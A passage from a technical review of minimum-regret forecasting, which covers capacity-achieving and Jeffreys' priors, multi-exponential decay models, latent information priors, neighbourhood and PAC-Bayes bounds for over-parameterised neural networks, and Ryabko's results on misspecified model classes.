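With several parameters, the points tend to lie on the edges of the parameter range. Mattingly and colleagues consider a radioactive sample with equal amounts of two isotopes, whose decay rates k₁ and k₂ are unknown. Someone measures its activity at two times, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ around

y_t = ½ (e^(−k₁t) + e^(−k₂t))

The possible pairs of values (y₁, y₂) fill a long, thin region of the plane. Each edge is a simpler model with one parameter, in which the two decay rates are equal, one isotope never decays, or one has already decayed completely.

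When the noise is large, the capacity-achieving prior puts all its weight on two corners, one where neither isotope decays and one where both vanish immediately. As the noise falls, new points appear first along the edge where the two rates are equal, then along the other edges, and finally in the interior. A direction shorter than about one standard deviation gets points only at its two ends, because points in between would be nearly indistinguishable from them. The prior moves from one effective parameter to two as the noise level σ falls from roughly 1/7 to 1/50. Reducing the noise that much takes about 50 times as much data, which Mattingly and colleagues compare to the difference between a week of measurements and a year.

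At σ = 1/10, they computed the mutual information I(w) for several priors:

| Prior | I(w) in bits |
|---|---|
| Capacity-achieving | 2.35 |
| Uniform along the edge with equal rates | 2.05 |
| Jeffreys' prior on both rates | 1.87 |
| Three corners only | 1.58 |

The first figure is the min-max regret. A model with a single decay rate comes closer to it than the full model does under Jeffreys' prior, even though the full model can produce every curve that the simpler one can.

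### Twenty-six decay rates

In *Far from Asymptopia*, Abbott and Machta (2023) extended this example to an average of d decaying exponentials, with d from 1 to 26. They used the same experiment for every d, with 26 measurements at times between 1 and 5, each with noise of standard deviation 0.1. They compared the capacity-achieving prior, which they found numerically, with Jeffreys' prior and with a log-normal prior on each decay rate.

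One of their scores was the average regret, I(w). Another, which they call *bias pressure*, is the regret under a particular model minus I(w). Under the capacity-achieving prior, bias pressure is zero for every model the prior gives weight to and never positive for the rest. For any other prior, adding the largest bias pressure to I(w) gives the worst-case regret of the mixture.

Beyond three parameters, the capacity hardly changed. Under Jeffreys' prior, I(w) fell as d rose and was below 1 bit at d = 26, so a forecaster who believed that prior would expect to learn almost nothing from the experiment. The largest bias pressure was over 500 bits, so under some model the mixture has a regret of more than 19 bits per measurement. The log-normal prior did better than Jeffreys' prior at high d, but its performance also declined.

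The companion review by Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, shows the effect on one set of 26 measurements. Jeffreys' prior leads to a good fit with three parameters, but with 26 parameters the centre of the posterior is 20 standard deviations from the data. If the best-fitting curve were the true one, using the centre of that posterior to forecast a repeat of the experiment would give a regret of about 290 bits. The capacity-achieving priors for 3 and 26 parameters are fairly similar, and both fit well.

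Exponentials are a convenient test case because they allow any number of parameters, so Abbott and Machta also tried two models of enzyme reactions. The largest bias pressure under Jeffreys' prior was about 14 bits with three rate constants and 28 with eight. In the three-parameter model, the capacity-achieving prior put most of its weight on edges that correspond to textbook approximations such as the Michaelis–Menten law. With eight parameters, the weight was on at least five edges, none of which described the reaction well alone. The min-max criterion therefore does not simply pick one smaller model.

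This evidence comes from a few models, though Abbott and Machta chose them because their geometry resembles that of many models in science. Favano and colleagues confirm the discreteness for coins, but their model has only one parameter, so it does not test the claims about high dimensions.

### Volume in directions nobody can see

Because Jeffreys' prior weights each region by its volume in standard errors, directions far too thin to measure still affect it.

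Abbott and Machta illustrate this with a cone. Suppose it is 50 standard deviations long and has 25 other directions, each much thinner than one standard deviation and tapering to nothing at the tip. Only the position along the cone affects the data noticeably. But halving the distance from the tip halves the width in each of the 25 thin directions, so Jeffreys' prior gives the position x along the cone a density proportional to x²⁵. The half nearer the tip gets a weight of 2⁻²⁶, or one part in 67 million. If the truth lies well inside that half, the mixture under Jeffreys' prior has a regret of 26 bits or more. The mixture under a uniform prior on x has a regret of about 3.6 bits almost everywhere along the cone.

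The asymptotic formula for the regret fails for the same reason. In this formula, a parameter whose range is L standard errors long adds log₂(L/4.13) bits to the regret. That is 3.6 bits for L = 50 but −8.7 bits for L = 0.01, which is impossible because a parameter that has almost no effect cannot reduce the regret.

Enough data would eventually make every direction long enough to measure. Abbott and Machta estimate that, with d parameters, this takes roughly 10^d repetitions of the experiment with exponentials. For 26 parameters and one second per repetition, that is over 200 million times the age of the universe. Quinn and colleagues put the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix at about 10⁻⁵⁰, which implies even more repetitions.

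The log-normal prior declines for a different reason, which matters for the expectation criterion. Under this prior, with a single decay rate, the predicted activity at time 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.26. With 26 independent rates, the average of the exponentials has a standard deviation of only 0.05, half the measurement noise. A prior chosen one rate at a time, to express ignorance about each, can therefore produce a confident forecast of the curve.

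The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to the capacity. A parameter that has no effect on the predictions doesn't change the set of distributions, so it doesn't change the capacity. A parameter with a tiny effect raises the capacity only slightly. The k in the (k/2) log₂ n rule is in effect the number of parameters that there is enough data to measure, so it can grow as n grows.

### What the min-max prior costs

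The prior changes with the amount of data, n, so a min-max forecaster who receives more data than she planned for has to start again with a new prior. An ordinary Bayesian can instead use her current posterior as the prior for the additional data.

The min-max forecaster's guarantee for three tosses covers only those tosses, so she cannot simply keep using the same prior afterwards. That prior gives weight only to coins with biases of 0, ½ and 1. Once she has seen one head and one tail, only the fair coin remains, and she will forecast 50% forever. If the coin has a 90% chance of heads, she then loses 0.53 bits on average on every further toss.

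The prior also gives zero probability to nearly every parameter value, very likely including the true one. Quinn and colleagues reply that more data would call for a new prior with more points. They argue that placing weight on separate points is no worse than rounding a measurement to a sensible number of digits along directions the data can resolve, and that it resembles physicists' practice of setting a negligible force to exactly zero along directions the data cannot resolve. These answers are good for someone forecasting a known number of observations, because the regret stays at or below C even under models to which the prior gives no weight. They help less if someone does not know how much data will come, or wants the posterior to express beliefs about the parameters themselves.

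Computing the prior is also difficult, and earlier numerical work had gone no further than two parameters. The Arimoto–Blahut algorithm needs a grid of parameter values, and a grid with only ten values for each of 26 parameters has 10²⁶ points. Abbott and Machta instead adjusted the positions and weights of a limited number of points, using an approximation to the mutual information.

Quinn and colleagues propose a substitute prior that is easier to sample. They draw simulated data from the NML distribution and record the parameter values that fit each draw best. Noise often pushes the data outside the range that the model can produce. The best fit is then on an edge of that range, so the prior gives the edges extra weight. In the example with 26 exponentials, this prior's mutual information came close to the capacity. The prior still depends on the noise level and therefore on the amount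 of data.

### Predicting only the next outcome

All these priors are designed for the total regret over the whole data set. A forecaster who already has training data may care only about regret on future outcomes. *Bayesian Predictive Densities Based on Latent Information Priors* (Komaki, 2010) solved the min-max problem for that case. A *latent information prior* maximises the conditional mutual information between the model and the future outcome, given the data already observed. This is the average amount of information about the model that the future outcome would add to the observed data. Its maximum, the conditional capacity, equals the smallest achievable worst-case regret on the future outcome, and the latent information prior leads to the forecast that achieves it.

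The two problems can have very different answers. Suppose that a coin of unknown bias has landed heads once, and compare three forecasts for the second toss:

| Rule | Probability of a second head | Second-toss regret if two-headed | Second-toss regret if fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max over both tosses | 0.94 | 0.09 | 1.09 |
| Min-max for the second toss alone | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Laplace's rule | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.08 |

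The regrets are averages over both results of the first toss, with the mirror-image forecast after tails. The rule for both tosses can have a regret of 1.09 bits on the second toss of a fair coin because its 50% forecast on the first toss has no regret for that coin. If only the second toss counts, the first toss no longer offsets this high regret. The latent information prior gives weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to biases of 0, ½ and 1, and its regret is at most 0.32 bits for any coin.

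Komaki computed such priors for a class of eleven coins, with biases of 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, and for various numbers of observed and future tosses. With no observed tosses and 1,000 future ones, the prior is almost uniform, since 1,000 tosses are enough to distinguish most of the coins. With few observed and few future tosses, only a few coins have positive weight. After many observed tosses, the weight moves towards the coins with biases near ½, presumably because these are the hardest to distinguish and so leave the most to learn. The prior therefore depends on both how much data the forecaster has and how much she must predict. Komaki notes that it is usually hard to find unless the class is finite.

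## 2017 to 2025: over-parameterised networks and bounds that depend on the true model

A neural network computes an output from an input, such as an image, using many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to fit a set of examples, and a network is *over-parameterised* if it has more parameters than training examples. An image classifier gives each possible label a probability, so every setting θ of its parameters defines a distribution P_θ of labels given images. The class of all these distributions is so large that its min-max regret is too large to give a useful guarantee, yet networks trained on real data often predict well. Regret bounds that depend on the true model offer one explanation.

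### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on 50,000 photographs in ten categories, after replacing the labels with random ones. The networks learned to reproduce the random labels perfectly. When trained on the correct labels, networks of the same design classified most new photographs correctly. Montanari (2025), in *Overparametrized models*, counts it among the surprises of machine-learning practice that a model complex enough to fit random labels still does well on clean test data.

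If a class can fit every labelling of n images, its min-max regret on those images is vacuous, for the same reason as it was for the class of fixed sequences of heads and tails. With ten possible labels, the regret is about n log₂ 10 bits, or 3.32 bits per image. For 50,000 images, that is about 166,000 bits, whether the labels are correct or random.

Other worst-case measures fail in the same way. The *VC dimension* of a class is the largest number of examples it can label in every possible way, and the *Rademacher complexity* measures how well it can fit random labels on average. Both are too large to give a useful bound when a network can fit random labels to its whole training set. *A Theory of Universal Learning* makes a related criticism of the standard theory of classification, which requires one guarantee to hold for every data distribution. Real data are rarely the worst case, and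 learning in practice can be much faster than that theory predicts.

### Keeping the mixture without the average

Feder and colleagues therefore reject the min-max criterion for classes like these. The expectation criterion at least gives a usable predictor, the mixture, but they doubt that its average regret is informative. If most parameter settings of a network produce nearly arbitrary labels, the average is high even when the mixture quickly learns every model that could describe real photographs. The same thing happened with the half-and-half prior on coins and fixed sequences.

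Prior-weighted average regret would be more informative if real data resembled the output of a randomly chosen network. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Deep Learning* studies how much data a learner needs when a deep network generates the data, and aims to avoid both parameter counting and bounds that grow exponentially with depth. Whether photographs or texts resemble such data has to be tested empirically.

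Feder and colleagues propose keeping the mixture Q_w, with a uniform or nearly uniform prior over the parameters, and examining its regret separately under each possible true model. This gives a non-uniform guarantee, in which the regret under a model depends on that model's *weight*, the total prior probability of all models within a small KL divergence of it. They call a model simple if its weight is large and complex if its weight is small.

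### The neighbourhood bound

Let P_θ₀ be the true model, and let Θ₀ be the set of all θ with D(P_θ₀||P_θ) ≤ nε², meaning that P_θ is within ε² per symbol of the truth. The prior gives this set a total weight w(Θ₀). Since the mixture is an average over all models, leaving out those outside Θ₀ can only lower it:

Q_w(x) ≥ w(Θ₀) · Q₀(x)

where Q₀ is the average of the models in Θ₀, with their weights rescaled to add up to one. This is the dominance bound applied to a group of similar models. Dividing P_θ₀(x) by both sides and taking logarithms gives

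log₂ [P_θ₀(x)/Q_w(x)] ≤ log₂ [1/w(Θ₀)] + log₂ [P_θ₀(x)/Q₀(x)]

Now average both sides over data from the true model:

D(P_θ₀||Q_w) ≤ log₂ [1/w(Θ₀)] + D(P_θ₀||Q₀)

KL divergence is convex, so D(P_θ₀||Q₀) is at most the average of D(P_θ₀||P_θ) over the models in Θ₀. None of these exceeds nε², so neither does their average. Dividing by n gives the bound on regret per symbol:

(1/n) D(P_θ₀||Q_w) ≤ ε² + (1/n) log₂ [1/w(Θ₀)]

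The derivation uses no approximations, and the bound holds for every ε². A larger ε² raises the first term but adds models to Θ₀, which lowers the second. The forecaster does not have to choose ε², because it appears only in the analysis.

For 1,023 tosses of a fair coin and a uniform prior, three choices of neighbourhood give these bounds on the total regret, in bits:

| Biases in Θ₀ | nε² | log₂ [1/w(Θ₀)] | Bound |
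|---|---|---|---|
| 49.5% to 50.5% | 0.1 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 48.4% to 51.6% | 0.7 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 45% to 55% | 7.4 | 3.3 | 10.7 |

The second row is close to the best choice. It covers the coins within one standard error of the true coin, and its bound is less than 2 bits above the actual regret of 4.0 bits.

The size of the class affects the bound only through w(Θ₀). Doubling the volume of the parameter space by adding models that are nothing like the true one halves this weight and raises the bound by 1 bit. If a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of a network's parameter settings behaves almost exactly like the true model, the regret is at most about 1,000 bits, or 0.001 bits per symbol over a million symbols, whether the network has ten thousand parameters or ten billion.

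### Effective parameters

Nobody can compute w(Θ₀) exactly for a realistic network, so Feder and colleagues estimate it from the Fisher information matrix at the true parameters. The matrix for the whole sequence has d eigenvalues, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d, one for each of d perpendicular directions in parameter space. Moving the parameters a distance δ along direction i produces a KL divergence of about ½λ_iδ² nats. A direction with a tiny eigenvalue is *flat*, because even a large move along it hardly changes the predictions.

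The calculation is simplest in nats. A divergence of nε² allows a move of √(2nε²/λ_i) along direction i. Suppose the prior is uniform over a ball of radius R around the true parameters. Along a flat direction the allowed move is longer than R, so the direction does not reduce the weight. If the other k directions are not flat, then

w(Θ₀) ≈ ∏_{i≤k} √(2nε²/λ_i)/R

and the bound on total regret becomes

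nε² − (k/2) ln(2nε²) + ½ Σ_{i≤k} ln(R²λ_i)

The derivative with respect to ε² is n − k/(2ε²), which is zero at ε² = k/(2n). Substituting this value gives

total regret ≤ ½ Σ_{i≤k} ln(eR²λ_i/k) nats

The same formula with log₂ in place of ln gives the regret in bits. A direction counts towards k, which Feder and colleagues call the *effective number of parameters*, if its eigenvalue is above k/R². The June 2025 version of their paper has slightly different constants because it expands the divergence in nats but counts the bound in bits. It also gives the best ε² as k/(2n log₂ e), when the minimum in bits is at k log₂ e/(2n). Together these errors make the printed bound about 0.11 bits too low for each effective parameter, but they don't change the main terms.

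The eigenvalues normally grow in proportion to n, so write λ_i = nμ_i. If every parameter can range from −a to a, a ball that encloses the whole range has R² = a²d. The bound in bits is then

(k/2) log₂ n + (k/2) log₂(d/k) + ½ Σ_{i≤k} log₂(ea²μ_i)

When k is fixed and n and d are large, the main part is (k/2)(log₂ n + log₂ d). The total number of parameters, d, appears only inside a logarithm.

For a network with a million parameters, of which 100 are effective, and a sequence of a million symbols, the bound is 1,733 bits, or 0.0017 bits per symbol, when a²μ_i = 1 for each effective direction. If all million parameters were effective, the bound would be about 10.7 bits per symbol. Enlarging the network to a billion parameters, with still only 100 effective, adds just 498 bits to the original bound.

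One can also read the 1,733 bits as the length of a description. About 997 bits encode the values of the 100 effective parameters to a precision of 1/√n, as in a smooth family. The other 736 bits are roughly half the number needed to identify which 100 of the million parameters are effective. Feder and colleagues note this discrepancy and describe the comparison as heuristic.

This estimate only approximates the exact neighbourhood bound. It uses the quadratic formula for the divergence out to a distance R along the flat directions, although the formula is accurate only near the true parameters. It also places the true parameters at the centre of the ball and assumes that the eigenvalues are proportional to n. Finally, it counts only one region of parameter space. Symmetries, such as swapping two neurons in the same layer without changing the network's predictions, create further regions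 that add to the weight, so ignoring them can only make the bound too high.

### How layers create simple models

For linear models, the weight hardly varies with θ. If a label is a weighted sum of the inputs plus Gaussian noise, the Fisher information matrix is proportional to the matrix of average products of the inputs, which does not depend on θ. Feder and colleagues conclude that all linear models have practically the same regret. They also see no reason why most eigenvalues of this matrix should be small. That seems doubtful for images, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. The Gaussian-process bound also fell from 161 bits to 4 when the inputs were identical. But even if a linear class has few effective parameters, it has the same number for every θ, so none of its members is especially simple.

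Stacking layers changes this, even if each layer is linear. Suppose a label equals c·x plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, where each input x is 1 or −1 and the slope c lies between −1 and 1. A one-layer network has c as its only parameter. A two-layer network multiplies x by a and then by b, so that c = ab, and a four-layer network multiplies it by four parameters. All three can produce exactly the same slopes. With a uniform prior on every parameter and 10,000 labels, taking slopes within 0.01 of the true one as the neighbourhood gives these bounds on total regret, in bits:

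| Layers | True slope 0 | True slope 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 19.7 |

A product is close to zero if any of its factors is, so many parameter settings give a slope near zero, while a slope of 0.9 requires every factor to be large. Adding layers therefore lowers the regret when the true slope is near zero and raises it when the true slope is 0.9, even though the set of models stays the same. For full layers, Feder and colleagues cite results on products of random matrices, whose eigenvalues separate exponentially as the number of layers grows. A uniform prior over many layers thus favours combined matrices with only a few large eigenvalues.

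More generally, many parameter settings of a layered network give the same or nearly the same distribution, and some distributions have far more such settings than others. Feder and colleagues think this redundancy is why a class with billions of parameters can learn from limited data. It would also explain *flat minima*, the common finding that training ends at settings where many parameters can change without much effect on the loss.

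### Evidence from networks

Feder and colleagues tested the idea with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their network had 7,154 parameters in two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They trained it on 10,000 examples of three kinds: real images with their correct labels, real images with random labels, and random images. They then computed the eigenvalues of the empirical Fisher information, which is estimated from the gradients of the log-likelihood at each example. With real data, the eigenvalues dropped quickly to small values. In both random cases, they barely declined, and the gradients were larger.

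The theory predicts this pattern, since random data require the network to use all its parameters. But the experiment measured eigenvalues, not the weight itself. The network also had fewer parameters than training examples, so it was not over-parameterised in the usual sense. Feder and colleagues cite several larger studies that found many near-zero eigenvalues in deep networks, and they say more systematic evidence would be welcome.

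A more direct test, called Guess and Check, avoids gradient descent by repeatedly drawing a network's parameters at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. This procedure samples from the Bayesian posterior. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) report that Chiang and colleagues found in small experiments that such networks predicted new examples as well as networks trained by gradient descent. Random guessing does not favour any network that fits the data over another, so the bias towards networks that generalise must come largely from how parameters map to functions.

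Buzaglo and colleagues prove a guarantee for this procedure. Suppose that some fixed network, the *teacher*, produces the labels without noise, and let p be the probability that a network with random parameters computes the same function as the teacher. Guess and Check then needs about 1/p guesses at most, so in effect it selects from a list of 1/p functions drawn before anyone saw the data. By the standard bound for a finite list, the chosen network has an error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples exceeds

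[ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)]/ε

To bound p, they assume that each parameter takes one of Q values, including zero, all equally likely. A wide *student* network with one hidden layer and no bias terms copies a narrower teacher if some of its hidden neurons have the same incoming and outgoing parameters as the teacher's, and the rest have outgoing parameters of zero. The incoming parameters of the rest can take any of the Q values. With d₀ inputs, d₁ hidden neurons in the student and d₁* in the teacher, the student copies the teacher in this way with probability Q^(−d₀d₁* − d₁).

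With 784 inputs, a student of 1,000 hidden neurons, a teacher of 10, and 256 values per parameter, log₂(1/p) is at most 70,720 bits. Stating every parameter of the student would take 6.28 million bits. Doubling the student's width adds 8,000 bits to the bound on log₂(1/p) and doubles the number of bits needed to state the parameters. For the mixture under log loss, the dominance bound limits total regret to 70,720 bits, so the limit on regret per label falls below the vacuous level of 1 bit after 70,720 labels.

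The guarantee for Guess and Check is weaker in absolute terms. Guaranteeing an error rate below 10% with 95% confidence requires about 490,000 examples in this case, roughly eight times the number of training images in MNIST. So the theorem explains why extra width does little harm, but not why networks can learn from so few examples. It also assumes that a narrow teacher exists, which is plausible for many tasks but hard to check.

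Chris Mingard and colleagues measured the prior over functions in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). Their networks classified seven-bit strings as yes or no, so there were 2¹²⁸ possible functions. Networks with random parameters produced simple functions far more often than complex ones, and this bias offset the exponential growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. When the researchers weakened the bias by changing how they drew the random parameters, the networks generalised worse on simple targets. With a uniform prior over functions, the mixture would forecast 50% for every unseen input, as it did with the even prior over fixed sequences.

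Their result fits a suggestion by Feder and colleagues, who expect a natural mapping from parameters to functions to give each level of complexity roughly the same total probability. A two-stage mixture with equal class weights does this by design. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (2024) uses the losses of randomly drawn hypotheses to estimate how much *inductive bias*, or built-in preference for suitable solutions, a task requires. Neural networks contained large amounts of inductive bias compared with other expressive model classes, and tasks with more dimensions required more of it.

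### PAC-Bayes bounds

*PAC-Bayes* bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, also combine a prior with KL divergence. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Let π be a prior over networks, fixed before training, and let ρ be any distribution over networks chosen after seeing n examples. In a common form of the bound, the average error rate of networks drawn from ρ is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

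average training error + √{[KL(ρ||π) + ln(2√n/δ)]/(2n)}

With 60,000 examples, a divergence of 5,000 nats and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.20. If the networks made no errors on the training examples, the bound would guarantee an error rate below about 20% on new examples.

The bound of Feder and colleagues is mathematically closer to PAC-Bayes than their comparison suggests. They note that PAC-Bayes uses the divergence between posterior and prior, while their bound uses divergences from the true model, and that they place less emphasis on the choice of prior. But if ρ is the prior restricted to Θ₀ and rescaled, then KL(ρ||w) is exactly log 1/w(Θ₀). The neighbourhood bound is therefore the average divergence from the true model plus a divergence from the prior, and the prior matters just as much as in PAC-Bayes. Buzaglo and colleagues likewise show that, for Guess and Check, the PAC-Bayes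 divergence is at most ln(1/p).

*A Tight Excess Risk Bound via a Unified PAC-Bayesian–Rademacher–Shtarkov–MDL Complexity* (Grünwald and Mehta, 2017) connects PAC-Bayes to the min-max criterion as well. It defines a complexity measure that, for Bayesian-style estimators, is at most the divergence between posterior and prior. For estimators that minimise the training loss, the measure reduces to a generalised form of the NML regret, which is the min-max regret on the worst sequence.

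PAC-Bayes is practical because everything in the bound is observable. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) computed an error bound of about 16% for a network that sorted MNIST digits into two groups, even though it had many more parameters than training examples. The network's test error was about 3%. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi et al., 2024) used a closely related bound, based on compressing the trained model, to guarantee a log loss of at most about 12 bits per token for a model the size of the small GPT-2, with roughly 50,000 possible tokens. Guessing uniformly among the tokens gives 15.6 bits, so the bound is informative, but it is far above the loss that such models achieve.

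### The choice of parameters

A uniform prior depends on how one describes the models, for networks as well as for coins. In the example with slopes, all three networks have a uniform prior and the same set of models, but the bound for a slope of 0.9 ranges from 7.4 to 19.7 bits. Someone who uses a uniform prior is therefore still choosing a prior over the models when she chooses the architecture.

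One reply from Feder and colleagues is the theorem that a rival can beat a mixture by g bits or more only on models with a total prior weight of at most 2⁻ᵍ. With a uniform prior, these exceptions fill a negligible part of the parameter space. But this defines "most models" by parameter volume, the measure in dispute. In the four-layer network, slopes above 0.9 in absolute value fill about 0.0005% of the space, so a rival could save more than 17 bits on all of them without contradicting the theorem.

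Their other reply is that modern architectures match naturally occurring data well, so a uniform prior over the parameters is a good one. This is an empirical claim, and the experiments with random networks support it for small cases. Jeffreys' prior would remove the dependence on how the models are described, but it aims to make every regret equal. Feder and colleagues reject that aim because they want low regret for simple models, even if regret is higher for complex ones. The example with 26 decay rates showed that neither Jeffreys' prior nor a prior chosen parameter by parameter is automatically safe. The quality of a prior depends on the architecture and the data.

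### The unknown weight

As with any non-uniform guarantee, the forecaster cannot calculate in advance how much data she will need, because she does not know the weight of the true model. Feder (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Modern Machine-Learning*, acknowledges that the weight may be hard to evaluate and proposes the Fisher information as a tractable substitute. In practice, the forecaster would have to compute it at the trained parameters and assume that they are close to the true ones.

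The substitute is least reliable where the loss is exactly flat in some directions, which is common in networks. The essay *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* criticises attempts to measure the volume around a solution by fitting a paraboloid to the loss. The usual asymptotic theory fails where there are flat directions, and adding a small constant to the zero eigenvalues does not fix it.

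The two-layer slope model shows that the local estimate can be too low. If the true slope is zero and both parameters are zero, changing either one alone leaves the slope at zero. Both eigenvalues are then zero, so there are no effective parameters and the estimated regret is zero. But changing both parameters together alters the slope, and the mixture's actual regret after 10,000 labels is about 3.3 bits. The local estimate is therefore not always the upper bound that Feder and colleagues intend. The exact neighbourhood bound, which is 4.9 bits here, still holds because it does not use the quadratic formula.

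### One network instead of a mixture

The neighbourhood bound applies to the mixture, but developers usually deploy a single trained network. Feder and colleagues propose training several networks with *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, a variant of gradient descent that adds random noise to each step, and averaging their forecasts. This average approximates the mixture because suitable versions of the method visit parameter settings in proportion to their posterior probability. The researchers also suggest that one network may often come close enough, but they do not test this.

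When the divergence is nearly quadratic, one can calculate the difference in next-symbol regret between the mixture and a single network drawn from the posterior. After n independent examples, the posterior is approximately a Gaussian around the best-fitting parameters. The best-fitting parameters are about as far from the true ones as a random draw from the posterior is from the best-fitting ones. Each of these two errors contributes 1/(2n) nats per effective parameter, so with k effective parameters a network drawn from the posterior has an expected regret of k/n nats. The mixture and the best-fitting network each have a regret of k/(2n) nats, the usual rate for smooth families. With 100 effective parameters and a million examples, the regret on the next symbol is 0.00007 bits for the mixture and 0.00014 bits for a single draw.

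Feder and colleagues also give k/(2n) for the mixture, but the proof in their June 2025 version does not quite establish this. The proof bounds the mixture's regret by the average regret of single draws and then treats the error of the best-fitting parameters as negligible, but the bound is k/n when that error is included.

These figures assume that training has found parameters typical of the posterior, which fitting the training data does not ensure. Kohler and Krzyżak, in *Over-Parametrized Deep Neural Networks Minimizing The Empirical Risk Do Not Generalize Well*, show for a regression problem that over-parameterised networks can minimise the training loss and still predict new data poorly. This is compatible with the proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that badly generalising networks make up an exponentially small share of those that fit the data, once the examples outnumber ln(1/p)/ε.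 A network drawn at random from those that fit will therefore almost never generalise badly. Ordinary gradient descent does not draw at random, so experiments are needed to show whether it avoids bad networks as reliably, and those of Chiang and colleagues were small.

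## 2016 to 2026: data from outside the assumed models or prior

Most of the guarantees so far assume that some model in the class generates the data. This is rarely true in practice. English text, for example, does not come from a Markov source of order 10. For many well-behaved classes, regret hardly rises when the assumption fails. But regret then compares the forecaster with the best model in the class, which may predict badly.

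### The closest model as benchmark

Suppose that the data come from a source P_φ in a set Φ, which contains the model class Θ and other distributions besides. Vituri and Feder define the regret of Q in this *misspecified* setting as

D(P_φ||Q) − D(P_φ||Θ), where D(P_φ||Θ) = min_θ D(P_φ||P_θ)

The entropy of the source cancels, so this regret is the expected log loss of Q minus that of the closest model in the class. If the source lies in the class, the closest model is the source itself, and the regret is the same as in the well-specified case. If Φ, the set of possible sources, contains every distribution, minimising the worst regret becomes Shtarkov's worst-sequence problem, which NML solves.

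The new benchmark can be very weak. Suppose that the class contains coins of every bias and the forecaster uses the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule for 1,000 tosses. The closest coin is fair for all three of these sources:

| Source | Loss of the closest coin | Loss of the forecaster | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1,000 | 1,004.6 | 4.6 |
| Heads and tails in strict alternation | 1,000 | 1,005.3 | 5.3 |
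| All heads or all tails, with equal probability | 1,000 | 5.8 | −994.2 |

On the alternating sequence, the forecaster has low regret but loses one bit per toss, even though the pattern is easy to continue. In the last row, she predicts almost perfectly, and her regret is far below zero because no single coin suits both possibilities.

For a countable class, the dominance bound still holds when the data come from outside the class, because it holds on every sequence. The neighbourhood bound also still holds if "close" models are defined as those whose expected loss under the true source is nearly as low as the best model's. In an uncountable class, however, there may be no prior that gives enough weight to such models.

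### A class that no mixture can use

Daniil Ryabko studied how far one can rely on mixtures when the class is completely arbitrary. His result for the well-specified case is positive. Ryabko (2019), in *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors*, proves that for every class and every predictor Q there is a mixture Q_w of countably many models from the class such that

D(P_θ||Q_w) ≤ D(P_θ||Q) + 8 log₂ n + O(log log n)

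for every model in the class and every n. The earlier result of Feder and Merhav, that some mixture is at least as good as any given Q, allows a different prior for each sequence length. Here one prior serves for all lengths, and the theorem needs no assumptions about the class. Over a million symbols, the main extra term is about 160 bits, or 0.00016 bits per symbol. This is negligible for a class that is hard to learn, though it is about 16 times the whole regret of the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule on a coin. Whether the log n term is necessary remains an open question.

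The theorem also covers classes in which regret per symbol cannot vanish. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2016) gives the example of the class of all fixed binary sequences in which the long-run frequency of 1s is one third. A coin with that bias loses 0.918 bits per symbol on each of them, and no predictor has a lower worst-case loss. Every model in the class is deterministic, so the coin is not in it, but a mixture of countably many of these sequences does as well as the coin in the long run. To build the mixture, the forecaster takes each length n = 2, 4, 8 and so on, and picks one sequence for every opening of that length in which the frequency of 1s is near one third. There are about 2^(0.918n) such openings, so weighting them equally gives a loss of about 0.918 bits per symbol.

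In *Things Bayes can't do*, Ryabko (2016) showed that in the misspecified case, for some classes of models, a predictor exists whose regret per symbol goes to zero on any data, while every mixture of the models has regret that grows in proportion to the number of symbols, n.

His counterexample uses the symbols 0, 1 and 2. A coin gives 1 with probability 0.11 and 0 otherwise, so its entropy is 0.5 bits per symbol. A sequence is typical if its frequency of 1s converges to 0.11 at the usual rate. The class has one model for each typical sequence x. This model makes the same forecasts as the coin as long as the data agree with x, and forecasts 2 forever after the first disagreement.

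If the data are one of the typical sequences, the matching model and the coin each lose about 500 bits on the first 1,000 symbols. A mixture gives these symbols the coin's probability, 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, multiplied by the total prior weight of the models whose sequences begin with them. There are about 2⁵⁰⁰ typical openings, so for most of them that weight cannot be much above 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. The mixture therefore loses about 1,000 bits, twice as much as the coin. A predictor that combines the coin with a list of sequences that are all 2s from some point on avoids the extra loss and has sublinear regret on all data.

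Each model predicts well only on data to which it assigns extremely low probability. If the model for x generated the data, they would usually depart from x within a few symbols and then consist entirely of 2s, which a mixture quickly learns to predict. The class is therefore easy to use when one of its models generated the data, but unusable otherwise. Ryabko argues that other ways of combining the models, such as methods based on description length, fail for the same reason.

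Ryabko recommends making the class large enough to include the true process, even if the worst-case regret per symbol then stays above zero. In his example, adding the single coin to the class is enough, but this fix is obvious only because the example is artificial. Someone who does not know what is missing may have to add many models. By the earlier results, adding many models need not do much harm if together they get a modest share of the prior weight, but it can ruin the min-max predictor. Ryabko also notes that there is no general test for whether a class is safe to use on data from outside it.

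### The min-max regret with a wider set of sources

Smooth families are usually safe. Barron and colleagues had raised the misspecified problem in 1998, but it received little attention until Feder and Polyanskiy (2021), in *Sequential prediction under log-loss and misspecification*, took it up. As Vituri and Feder restate the theory, the min-max regret equals

max_π { I(π) − Σ_φ π(φ) D(P_φ||Θ) }

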